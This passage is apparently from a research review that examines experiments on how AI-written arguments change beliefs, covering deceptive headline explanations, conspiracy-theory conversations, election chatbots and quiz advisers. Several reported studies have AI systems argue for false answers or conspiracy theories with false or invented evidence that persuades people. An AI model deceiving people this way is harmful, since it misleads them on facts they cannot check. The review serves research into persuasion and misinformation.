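The comparison is between four explanations and seven, so a single unusual headline could produce much of the difference. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for repeated use of the same headlines, but that adjustment is unreliable with so few headlines. The p = 0.02 result is therefore much weaker evidence than readers might assume from the number of participants.

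A better test would take one explanation, change a single step so that the conclusion no longer follows, and randomly assign each person to read one of the two versions. GPT-3 had written five deceptive explanations for every headline, so the researchers might have found valid and invalid ones for the same headline without editing any.

### What the validity coding captured

The explanations coded as valid for false headlines mostly fail a strict test of validity. The explanation for the Musk headline, for instance, was that he had offered to buy Facebook, which does not imply that he meant to delete it. Another false headline claimed that Putin had bombed a villa that Biden owned in Ukraine, and the AI's explanation was that bombs had hit a highway near the village where Biden had a villa. These explanations are relevant to their headlines, but the headlines could be false even if the explanations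 were true.

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the experiment, describes invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title", which is closer to what the researchers varied on the false headlines. If the slope for those headlines is real, it shows that people respond to whether a reason is on topic, which is much easier to judge than whether a conclusion follows.

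The coding causes a different problem on true headlines. Many valid explanations only deny the headline. One headline reported that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force, and the AI answered that the Florida House had not passed the bill. This is valid because the denial guarantees the conclusion, but it gives people hardly more reason to doubt the headline than the label "FALSE" would. But some invalid explanations did give people grounds for doubt. When a headline reported a poll showing that Biden's approval ratings had plummeted, the AI objected that a conservative group had paid for the poll. A biased sponsor is a reason to be less sure that the ratings fell, though it doesn't prove that they held up.

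This may be why validity made no difference on the true headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest another reason, that it takes a logical argument to make people believe something false but not to make them doubt something true. The experiment can't distinguish between the two reasons, because the valid explanations of true headlines also offered the least support beyond a denial.

The researchers' regression does not support their further claim that they found no effect of invalid explanations on belief in false headlines. Even for invalid explanations, ratings were 0.57 points higher after deceptive feedback than after honest feedback. Some or all of that difference could come from the label, but the belief of people who had read a bad reason for a wrong answer had not returned to its initial level.

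As another measure of logic, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that each premise supported the label. Moving from 0 to 1 was associated with 1.26 points more belief in false headlines, but 0.10 points less in true ones. The researchers' own coding showed the same asymmetry, but GPT-4's scores were estimates of what people would find convincing, so they are not an independent standard of quality.

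Nor did the effect of validity show up on trivia. In the preprint, another 610 people judged statements such as "Bugatti cars are made in Italy", and the researchers found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations of false statements. Explanations also added nothing to a wrong label on these. The label itself had a bigger effect than it did on headlines, raising belief by 1.19 points compared with a correct label, against 0.71. Perhaps people with no stake in a quiz question just take the AI's answer, in which case the logic of the explanation has little left to influence. (The full list labels the black-box statement correctly as false, so the reversed labels noted earlier are probably confined to the example.)

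Participants answered three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. If participants were catching bad logic, those who think more carefully should have caught more of it, but test scores had no significant relationship with how much deceptive explanations affected participants. The researchers did not check whether high scorers responded more to logical validity, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

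The experiment is also limited as evidence about current systems because it used an older model, GPT-3. The model defended a headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce with a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign. A newer model would seldom write something so disconnected unless asked to, and its flaws would be harder to spot. The difference in belief change between sound and subtly flawed arguments could therefore be smaller than the differences Danry and colleagues measured.

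### Emotional language and spotting fallacies

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether they could find the flaw in an argument. Unlike Danry and colleagues, they kept the flawed reasoning the same and changed the wording around it. They started with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies. One was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people are keeping them.

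Four language models then rewrote the arguments to make them more emotional, producing 800 versions. Some versions added a vivid image, such as ferrets darting playfully around the room, and others added a personal story or replaced neutral words with loaded ones. In an earlier check of 200 rewritten arguments, human judges found that 89% still contained the original fallacy. The researchers kept the models and methods that best preserved it, but some rewritten arguments may still have had different flaws.

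Three people read each argument, picked the fallacy from a list or chose "none", reported which emotion they felt, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues scored the choice of fallacy with F1, which combines how many cases of a fallacy people caught with how often they were right when they named it. The score fell from 0.563 on the original arguments to an average of 0.482 on the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. Loaded words lowered the score most for three of the four models, perhaps because they were mixed into the argument itself, while images and stories usually added a sentence without changing it.

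People still recognized most of the arguments as flawed, calling about 91% of the originals and about 86% of the emotional versions fallacious. However, the set contained no sound arguments, so these figures cannot show how well people tell good arguments from bad ones. Somebody who called everything fallacious would have got a perfect score. The participants also had a list of fallacies in front of them, whereas the Nijmegen students had to notice the flaws unprompted.

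Readers found arguments in which they saw no fallacy about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than average. Arguments they labeled circular ranked next, at only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Noticing a flaw may make an argument less persuasive, but the influence could also run the other way, since people who like an argument have less reason to call it fallacious. The same problem arises whenever a study uses readers' own ratings to measure argument quality.

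Emotional wording raised convincingness by only 0.04 standard deviations. Missed fallacies alone could explain roughly this increase, since five percentage points more misses, each adding about one standard deviation, would raise convincingness by 0.05. But an effect this small could easily have other causes, and the results for particular emotions only partly fit this explanation. Readers who felt fear or sadness were worse at naming fallacies and found the arguments more convincing. Readers who felt enjoyment also found them more convincing but were the best at naming the fallacies.

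Chen and colleagues measured ratings and detection, but they did not measure belief change because they never asked people whether they agreed with the claims before or after reading the arguments. A person can find an argument for keeping ferrets unconvincing and still like ferrets slightly more afterward, or admire an argument for something she already believed without changing her view.

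## Experiments that remove evidence from AI arguments

Researchers can also vary argument quality by removing the evidence from a message while keeping its conclusion the same. A condition that removes one ingredient of a message to see whether the message becomes less persuasive is called an *ablation*. If people change their beliefs less without the evidence, then something about the evidence was persuading them.

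Costello and colleagues used ablations to find out why conversations with an AI make people doubt conspiracy theories. They first reported the effect in 2024, when conversations in two experiments lowered belief in the participant's chosen theory by 17.0 and 12.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The effect was about as large two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs, so other explanations drew some interest. People might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, enjoyed a friendly conversation, or been overwhelmed by the amount of information. The change might also have come from how the researchers measured belief.

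### The procedure and the eight conditions

In Study 1, participants described a conspiracy theory they found believable and explained what had convinced them. GPT-4 condensed each person's answers into a one-sentence statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 ("Definitely false") to 100 ("Definitely true"). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 and rated the statement again. The AI saw what each person had written, so in most conditions it could respond to that person's reasons.

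The analysis included only people who named a conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50. Nearly half of those who opened the survey did not name one. The 1,290 people included had an average first rating of 81.8. The researchers randomly assigned them to a baseline conversation or one of seven variations.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
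|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform people, not persuade them | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | The AI had to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
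| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the theory before describing their evidence in detail | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |

Only No Facts clearly differed from the baseline.

### Taking out the evidence

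In the No Facts condition, the researchers told the AI not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies". It still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. After adjustment for people's first ratings, belief fell 7.2 points less than in the baseline, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 11.4. Among people who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 in the baseline, compared with 5.7% in No Facts.

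The 7.2 points are an estimate of how much more beliefs change when the AI gives an argument with evidence instead of almost no argument. This estimate is much less confounded than the one from the headline experiment because participants were randomly assigned, both groups discussed the same kinds of theory, and the AI always argued that the theories were false.

The AI may not have caused the whole 3.8-point fall in No Facts. Study 1 had no control group, but in Study 2 people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. If ratings in Study 1 would also have fallen by 1.4 points without persuasion, the AI's own effect was about 9.5 points with evidence and 2.4 without it, so removing the evidence removed about three-quarters of the effect. The interval for No Facts also extends down to 1.4, the same as the fall in Study 2's control group, so the AI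 may have had no effect without evidence.

This counts against the idea that people simply believe whatever an AI tells them. In both conditions, participants read the same introduction describing the AI as neutral, and the AI then disagreed with them. If its opinion had been enough to persuade them, No Facts should have worked about as well as the baseline. Trust in AI did make some difference. In data pooled from three experiments, the conversations lowered belief by 17.4 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation above average and by 10.7 points, still a large effect, among those one standard deviation below. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boissin and others in which participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

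People could still have deferred to the AI in a less obvious way, by trusting a reply because its many dates, names and government agencies made it look expert, without considering whether those details answered their objection. Removing the evidence also removes this appearance of expertise.

Costello and colleagues describe the No Facts instruction as removing several features together, including specific facts, citations and precision. The AI made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation in No Facts, compared with about 13 in the other conditions, and it cited credible sources in 2% of its first messages instead of 80%. The researchers also left out a phrase from the baseline instructions telling the AI to respond to the participant's own reasoning, so its replies may have been less tailored.

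Without the evidence, the AI used far more stories and analogies instead, and 91% of its first messages encouraged people to consider how others were affected, compared with 54% in the baseline. It asked people with theories about the September 11 attacks, for instance, to think about the victims and first responders. Someone who believes that the government murdered those victims may well feel sorry for them already, and may not see this as a reason to change her mind. The 7.2 points therefore measure the advantage of an evidence-based argument over an emotional appeal, which could be larger or smaller than its advantage over a plain statement of disagreement.

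### Good evidence and bad evidence that looks good

A bigger limitation is that the experiment compares some argument with almost none. To study most of the ways AI arguments could mislead people, an experiment would need to compare good evidence with bad evidence that looks good.

One of the AI's claims in these conversations was that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the flag was waving in the wind and the moon landing was therefore fake. Giving the flag's exact dimensions and manufacturer instead would have sounded just as specific but explained nothing. If the two answers lowered belief equally, the quality slope between them would be zero, even though the slope from No Facts to either could be steep.

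Langer's photocopier experiment shows how this could happen. When the favor was small, people agreed much more often if they were given a real reason than if they were given none, but an empty reason worked almost as well. An ablation that compared only a real reason with no reason would have missed this. Costello's participants had more at stake than Langer's, and their beliefs were probably harder to change, so they may have been more careful. The No Facts condition can't show whether they were, because people who check the evidence and people who accept anything that resembles evidence would both change their beliefs more in the baseline.

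In the obvious next experiment, the AI would make the same number of claims in the same style but support them with irrelevant or made-up evidence. As a manipulation check, independent judges would need to confirm that the evidence was worse and that the replies were equally long, clear and confident.

### Keeping the evidence and changing everything else

In the Just-the-Facts condition, the researchers told the AI to describe the evidence accurately and explain why the main claims were true or false. The AI used about as much evidence as in the baseline but was much less chatty and friendly, scoring 1.4 standard deviations lower on a measure of rapport. Belief still fell by 11.6 points, so the friendliness seems to have contributed little. The condition is a weaker test of whether persuasive intent matters, because an AI that explains in detail why a theory's claims are false is still arguing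 against it.

In the Concise condition, the AI wrote an average of 588 words per conversation, down from 1,226, and made 17.7 factual claims, down from 26.2. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the baseline. The AI mostly cut friendly and rhetorical material, while its use of evidence fell by only 0.35 standard deviations.

This result counts against the simplest explanation of why AIs that make more factual claims tend to be more persuasive, which is that belief change is proportional to the number of claims. If that were true, removing a third of the claims should have reduced belief change by about 3.5 points, but the 95% interval rules out a reduction of more than about 2. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence rather than a large amount of it. The short replies may have kept the strongest claims and dropped the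 weakest, which would fit Obermaier and Koch's finding that weak extra arguments can make a message less persuasive. But nobody rated the quality of the claims, so another possibility is that people simply need fewer than 17.

The Overt and Adversarial conditions kept the AI's instructions the same and changed what participants expected. Belief fell by 9.1 points when they knew the AI would try to change their minds and by 11.9 when they expected a debate.

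The last two conditions tested whether the way belief was measured explained the drop. The statement that people rated sometimes included their own evidence, so they could lower their rating without doubting the theory. For example, a person whose statement said that the moon landing was fake because the flag waved could lower her rating after learning that a rod held the flag out, and still think that the landing was fake. But belief fell by 13.3 points when the researchers had GPT-4 leave such evidence out of the statement. It also fell by 10.3 points when people rated the theory before explaining their reasons in detail, so the change did not depend on having just written out their case. These results make it more likely that people changed their minds about the theory and not only about a piece of evidence for it.

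How much can these null results rule out? Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. An ingredient that was responsible for a third of the effect could easily have escaped notice. The confidence intervals are more informative, because they show how large a loss is still compatible with the data:

- Concise could have lost up to about a fifth of the baseline effect.
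- Just-the-Facts and Adversarial could each have lost up to about a third.
- Overt could have lost slightly more than half.

There is fairly good evidence that long replies are unnecessary, and much weaker evidence that it makes no difference whether people know the AI's aim.

All of these conditions also kept the evidence, so comparing them shows differences in total persuasion, not in how much persuasion depends on argument quality. People who expect an attempt to change their minds might examine the evidence more closely and so respond more to its quality. Estimating this interaction would require a version of the Overt condition without facts.

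### One message instead of a conversation

Study 2 had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. One group had the baseline conversation, another read a single message the AI wrote in response to their reasons, and a control group chatted about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 in the control group.

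The single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the conversation worked better, so the exchange of messages probably adds something. Some of the difference may come from who stayed in the study, since 5.1% of people dropped out of the conversation and 0.8% dropped out after starting the single-message condition. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not changing their belief, the gap falls from 2.9 points to 2.2.

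If one message can produce most of the belief change, the AI doesn't need to wear people down over several rounds. Better experiments on argument quality would also be easier to run, because a researcher can take a finished message, weaken one piece of evidence and leave every other word unchanged. That is hard to do in a live conversation, where the AI's next reply depends on what the participant says.

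However, Study 2 did not include a version without facts, so the finding that removing evidence matters for conspiracy beliefs comes only from tests of GPT-4. Nobody knows whether argument quality affects belief change as much in a single message as in a conversation. A newer model might be more persuasive without evidence than GPT-4 was, in which case argument quality would have a smaller effect.

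### Which strategies went with larger changes

The researchers had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 strategies, such as citing credible sources or telling stories. They combined these ratings into five broader scores. They then estimated how much belief change was associated with each score in four of the conditions (Baseline, Just-the-Facts, Concise and No Facts), holding the condition and the other scores constant.

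| Strategy | Extra fall in belief per standard deviation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 4.85 (2.29 to 7.25) |
| Sources and experts | 3.24 (1.39 to 5.20) |
| Rapport and common ground | -0.11 (-2.19 to 1.86) |
| Harms and empathy | -0.83 (-2.61 to 0.92) |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | -1.09 (-2.85 to 0.78) |

This pattern agrees with the randomized comparisons, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions, not the strategies it used in each conversation. Those strategies depend partly on the participant, because the AI can rebut a specific claim more easily than a vague suspicion. People who give specific reasons may also be easier to persuade, perhaps because they care more about evidence. That would make facts look more effective than they are.

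The model appears to overstate the effect of facts. It attributes 11.1 points of the gap between No Facts and the baseline to the lower score for facts and evidence. This is 69% of the total that it attributes to all five strategies, so the total must be about 16 points, but the actual gap was only about 7 points. For both figures to be right, the No Facts instruction would have to have made the AI about 9 points more persuasive in some way unrelated to the five strategies, which is hard to believe. The table is better evidence for the order of the strategies than for the size of their effects.

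Participants' own explanations support the same conclusion. Those who had become less certain mostly said that the AI's facts and logic had persuaded them, while those whose certainty hadn't dropped often complained of too little depth or evidence. But people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and they may credit the facts because that is more flattering than saying the AI sounded clever.

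More open-minded people may also have changed their beliefs more. In data from one of the 2024 experiments, the treatment effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in scores on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, but every participant received either evidence-based arguments or no arguments, so the open-minded ones may just have been easier to persuade in general. Participants also filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so the conversation could have influenced their answers.

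### Removing facts from arguments about candidates

Conspiracy theories might be an unusually favorable case for evidence, because many of them make specific claims that an AI can refute. Choosing a politician depends on values and loyalties as well as facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment during the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100 and said how they would vote. They then talked to an AI that supported one of the candidates, and answered the same questions again. For some participants, the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, and it mostly told stories instead.

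The researchers' main outcome was the preference rating. They told reviewers that removing facts significantly reduced the AI's effect on these ratings in both countries (peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*).

The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, the AI that supported the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, increased the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without them. But removing facts made no significant difference to the AI that supported his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or to either AI in Poland. Removing facts may still have reduced belief change in those cases, because voting intention is a crude measure of it. Someone who moves from 80 to 65 on the preference scale will usually still vote for the same candidate. The estimates were also imprecise. In Poland, the interval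 for the AI that supported Rafał Trzaskowski with facts ran from 4.5 to 14.4 percentage points.

The no-facts instruction was at least as blunt as the one in the conspiracy experiment. The researchers told the AI to focus on the candidate's qualifications, policies and vision, but only in general terms, without specific facts. One reviewer called part of the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" and wondered what an unspecific fact would be. If the instruction made the AI vague or awkward, some of the lost persuasion could be due to that rather than to the missing evidence.

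Two other conditions in Poland make it less likely that the AI would have become less persuasive after just any change to its instructions. When the researchers told it not to personalize its arguments, it was about as persuasive as before. When they removed their detailed advice on how to persuade and told it only which candidate to support, the estimated difference was 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. These conditions are only a partial check, because neither prohibited the AI from using an ordinary form of argument.

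Lin and colleagues also found no association between the accuracy of the AI's claims and how much it persuaded people. This comparison comes closer to separating the effect of good evidence from that of bad evidence that looks good. In an earlier experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, the AI that supported Donald Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one that supported Kamala Harris, but was only slightly less persuasive, if at all. Together with the ablation, these results raise the possibility that voters respond to whether an argument contains factual claims and not to whether the claims are true.

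The evidence on whether accuracy affects persuasion is weak, because the researchers did not randomly assign the accuracy of the claims. The AI's accuracy varied with the candidate and the topic, and both could affect how easy it is to persuade someone. In the American experiment, conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities, which would fit the conclusion that accuracy makes an AI more persuasive. The researchers recommend an experiment that varies accuracy directly.

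## Experiments in which AI argues for true and false answers

Lin and colleagues could only observe how accurate the AI's claims were. Other researchers have more control because they ask questions with known answers and randomly assign an AI to argue for the right or wrong one. The *truth advantage* is how much more successful a persuader is when arguing for the true answer than for a false one. There are usually better arguments for true answers, so if people respond to good arguments, true answers should win more often.

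### Why truth is an imperfect substitute for quality

A persuader can argue badly for a true answer or well for a false one. Ordinary people whom Jones and colleagues asked to argue for true answers made false statements in 35% of the conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Some true answers are hard to defend. One question was whether 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, but advisers had more success arguing that it doesn't.

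Language models were more consistent. According to GPT-5.5's labels of the transcripts, they made false statements in 7% of conversations when they argued for true answers and in 94% when they argued for false ones. When the persuader is an AI, the truth of its answer therefore predicts the truth of its premises well, but predicts much less well how strong the argument looks to someone who can't check those premises.

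People may also partly know the answer already. They would then accept a true answer more readily than a false one even if the AI gave no reasons, so the truth advantage would partly reflect their prior knowledge. A bare-assertion arm, in which the AI states an answer without arguing for it, can correct for this. If true answers have a 20-point advantage with arguments and a 15-point advantage without them, the arguments account for only 5 points.

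### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues wrote their 30 questions to be difficult. One is whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock into the pool (it goes down). Students in a pretest got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, participants answered all 30, rated their confidence from 0 to 100%, and then discussed five with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. After exclusions, the experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants.

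The researchers also varied the adviser's track record. In the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never. Therefore, an adviser that argues for the truth in the third conversation has usually been right before, which could make it more persuasive whatever it says. To avoid this, the researchers pooled each participant's first conversation, when the adviser had no record, with the final conversations in which its answer was equally likely to be true or false. They counted only cases where the adviser disagreed with the participant.

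| Adviser and conversation | Number of conversations | Average confidence beforehand | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, first | 290 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| LLM, final | 387 | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Human, first | 56 | 86% | 51% | 43% |
| Human, final | 122 | 89% | 65% | 33% |

Across all 677 conversations with a language model, the truth advantage was 10 percentage points (81% against 71%, p = 0.011), but it was much larger when people started out confident. The researchers' model predicts an advantage of about 1 point for people who were initially 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

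Each question had only two possible answers, so an adviser who disagreed with a participant was right whenever the participant was wrong. The truth advantage is therefore how much more often people gave up wrong answers than right ones. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of changing an answer fell only from 83% to 77% among people who were wrong, but from 82% to 60% among people who were right.

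A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right often know why they are right, so they can check the adviser's argument against their own reasons. Confidence alone is not enough, since 45% of answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Part of the advantage arose because the language models sometimes conceded that the participant was right. They did so in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, the model defending the false answer conceded 54% of the time. Excluding all conversations with a concession reduced the pooled truth advantage from 0.55 to 0.43 log-odds (p = 0.053), although its relationship with confidence became stronger. The true figure may be higher than 0.43, because some models probably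 conceded in response to participants who had spotted the flaw.

People who said they enjoy thinking hard were also more difficult to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation, while people who rated themselves as experts in the subject were not. Because the researchers held the truth of the adviser's answer constant in this analysis, it shows that people who like thinking resist advice more in general. The elaboration likelihood model would predict that they are also better at telling good advice from bad, but this analysis doesn't show that.

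### Human and AI advisers

The claim that the truth helps human persuaders but not language models comes from Experiment 4. In the final conversations, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood (p = 0.001). GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively (p = 0.060).

This is weak evidence of a difference between humans and AI. The truth advantages, 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). GPT-5's advantage is also close to the 17 points predicted from the pooled data for people this confident, so the experiment gives little reason to think its truth advantage was zero.

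If the difference is real, it may be because people are bad at lying. When human advisers argued for the answer they had chosen themselves, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. When they had to argue for an answer they had rejected, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was true and 26% if it was false. A language model may have less trouble defending a false answer it has rejected, in which case the larger advantage of true answers among human advisers would reflect the persuader's skill rather than the listener's judgment.

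GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of conversations when arguing for false answers and about 5% when arguing for true ones, compared with 88% and 35% for human advisers. If listeners were good at detecting false statements, GPT-5 should have had the larger truth advantage, because its accuracy differed more between true and false answers.

### Separating the argument from the answer

In Experiment 3, some participants had conversations with the adviser, while others saw only a message telling them which answer was correct. In the first four rounds, among people who never found out whether the adviser was right, conversations persuaded 81% when the answer was true and 48% when it was false. The message alone persuaded 25% when the answer was true and 32% when it was false. True answers were no easier to accept on their own, which suggests that the 33-point advantage for true answers came from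 something in the conversations.

This comparison comes closest of any in these experiments to measuring a quality slope, but it mixes the truth of the current answer with the adviser's record, because the adviser was either always right or always wrong in those four rounds. In the first round, before there was any record, the figures for conversations were 65% and 59%. Jones and colleagues note that without feedback the record made no difference to the final conversation, so it probably made little difference earlier. That leaves unexplained why the advantage grew over the four rounds, especially as it didn't grow in Experiment 2.

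The researchers conclude that the truth advantage emerges only through conversation. But the experiment doesn't show that the back-and-forth matters, because the bare message, unlike the conversations, gave no reasons. A single written argument might have produced the same advantage.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a far larger truth advantage. The main experiment had 1,242 participants, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading quiz takers to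 choose the assigned answer.

| Persuader | Quiz takers chose its answer when it was right | Quiz takers chose its answer when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 43 points |
| Human | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

Most of this gap would exist without any persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, so they would have matched the answer Claude argued for 70% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, a gap of 40 points.

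Comparing quiz takers with the people who worked alone gives a better estimate. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Measured in points, the truth advantage was slightly negative. But only about 30% of answers could be corrected, while 70% could be spoiled. If nobody moved away from Claude's answer, it won over about 41% of the people who would otherwise have been wrong and 22% of those who would have been right. (The percentages in the table imply 62% and 23%. The two sets should agree, since anyone who follows a truthful persuader gets the question right, so these estimates are rough.)

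Measured this way, the quiz resembles the first conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who also counted only people who disagreed with the adviser. The advantage was 22 points in those conversations (82% versus 60%) and 19 points in the quiz, based on its accuracy figures. A difference in method may therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

The remaining differences could also matter. The quiz questions were easier, so people had more knowledge to help them resist wrong answers. People who get an easy question wrong are often unsure, and might have followed Claude even if it had given no argument. Liu and colleagues had no bare-assertion arm to test this. Jones and colleagues didn't pay for correct answers, and in two of their experiments chose the final question from those participants were least sure about.

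### What people learn from feedback

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues examined the effect of the adviser's track record. The final question was always one the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and every adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people in the conversation groups changed their minds.

| | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Adviser wrong in all four earlier conversations |
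|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied far more on the adviser that had been right. Without it, they followed the adviser that had been wrong slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

All four groups heard arguments for false answers, so these figures are not evidence of a truth advantage. They show that people learned whom to trust, which did not help them recognize a bad argument. After feedback had shown that the adviser was reliable, 67% of people gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had heard from an equally reliable adviser without feedback. Bare messages produced a similar pattern at a lower level, persuading 25% and 6% of people with feedback and 19% and 16% without it.

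Even with feedback, in Experiment 1, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people who were unsure of their answers. In Experiment 2, which had no feedback, about 90% of people followed the adviser in the final conversation, regardless of its record.

In Experiment 2, people without feedback estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, rating the frequency of errors at 3.0 and 4.0, respectively, on a 7-point scale. But they didn't act on this when deciding whether to follow the next piece of advice. Someone can therefore find an argument unconvincing without becoming more skeptical of the adviser who made it.

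The quiz takers seem to have been somewhat better at this. They became less likely to follow Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question or 14 points over the quiz, while their acceptance of its right answers barely changed. They were also less likely to follow Claude after a question on which they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite its arguments (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). Some of this difference could be because more knowledgeable people are more likely both to stay confident and to resist later. But the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference (59.1%, compared with 60.0%), so knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation.

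### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's earlier experiments with conspiracy theories tested only arguments against the theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), they and a larger team asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

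Participants in Study 1 started at an average of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, so they had plenty of room to move either way. This makes the comparison fairer than in the quiz, where many more people could lose a right answer than gain one.

| Study and AI | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, GPT-4o | 13.6 | 12.1 |
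| Study 2, GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Study 3, GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Study 4, Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Study 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

In the first two studies, the AI was about equally persuasive on either side. The truth advantage was -1.5 points in Study 1 (95% interval -4.0 to 1.0) and 1.0 in Study 2 (-1.7 to 3.6). The intervals rule out a truth advantage of more than about 4 points, which is good evidence that belief change depended little, if at all, on whether the conclusion was true. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that the truth has little advantage among people who are unsure. One weakness is that the studies had no control group, so a small general fall in ratings would make the AI look less persuasive when it argued for the theories and more persuasive when it argued against them.

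Although the average change in belief was the same in both directions, large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that condition, compared with 7% when the AI argued for a theory. The AI more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it than that it was almost certainly true.

The arguments for the theories were clearly less accurate than the arguments against them. A search-based AI checked the claims and gave those in Study 2 an average accuracy of 67.5 out of 100 when the persuading AI argued for a theory and 87.0 when it argued against one. Yet participants in both studies rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger and as containing more new information. Invented evidence can be very convincing if the reader believes it is real, and the participants had little chance to check.

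### Restricting the AI to accurate information

In Study 3, the researchers told the AI to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The average accuracy of its claims supporting the theories rose to 85.6, and their effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories were about as persuasive as before, so a truth advantage of about 6 points appeared.

Some of this advantage arose because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it should have, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its effect in Study 2, or about 7.6 points. So roughly 4 of the 7 points lost between the two studies came from less persuasive arguments, and 3 came from the AI not arguing for the theory. The researchers also compared conversations in which the AI argued for the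 theory with similar ones in which it argued against it, and found a truth advantage of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1).

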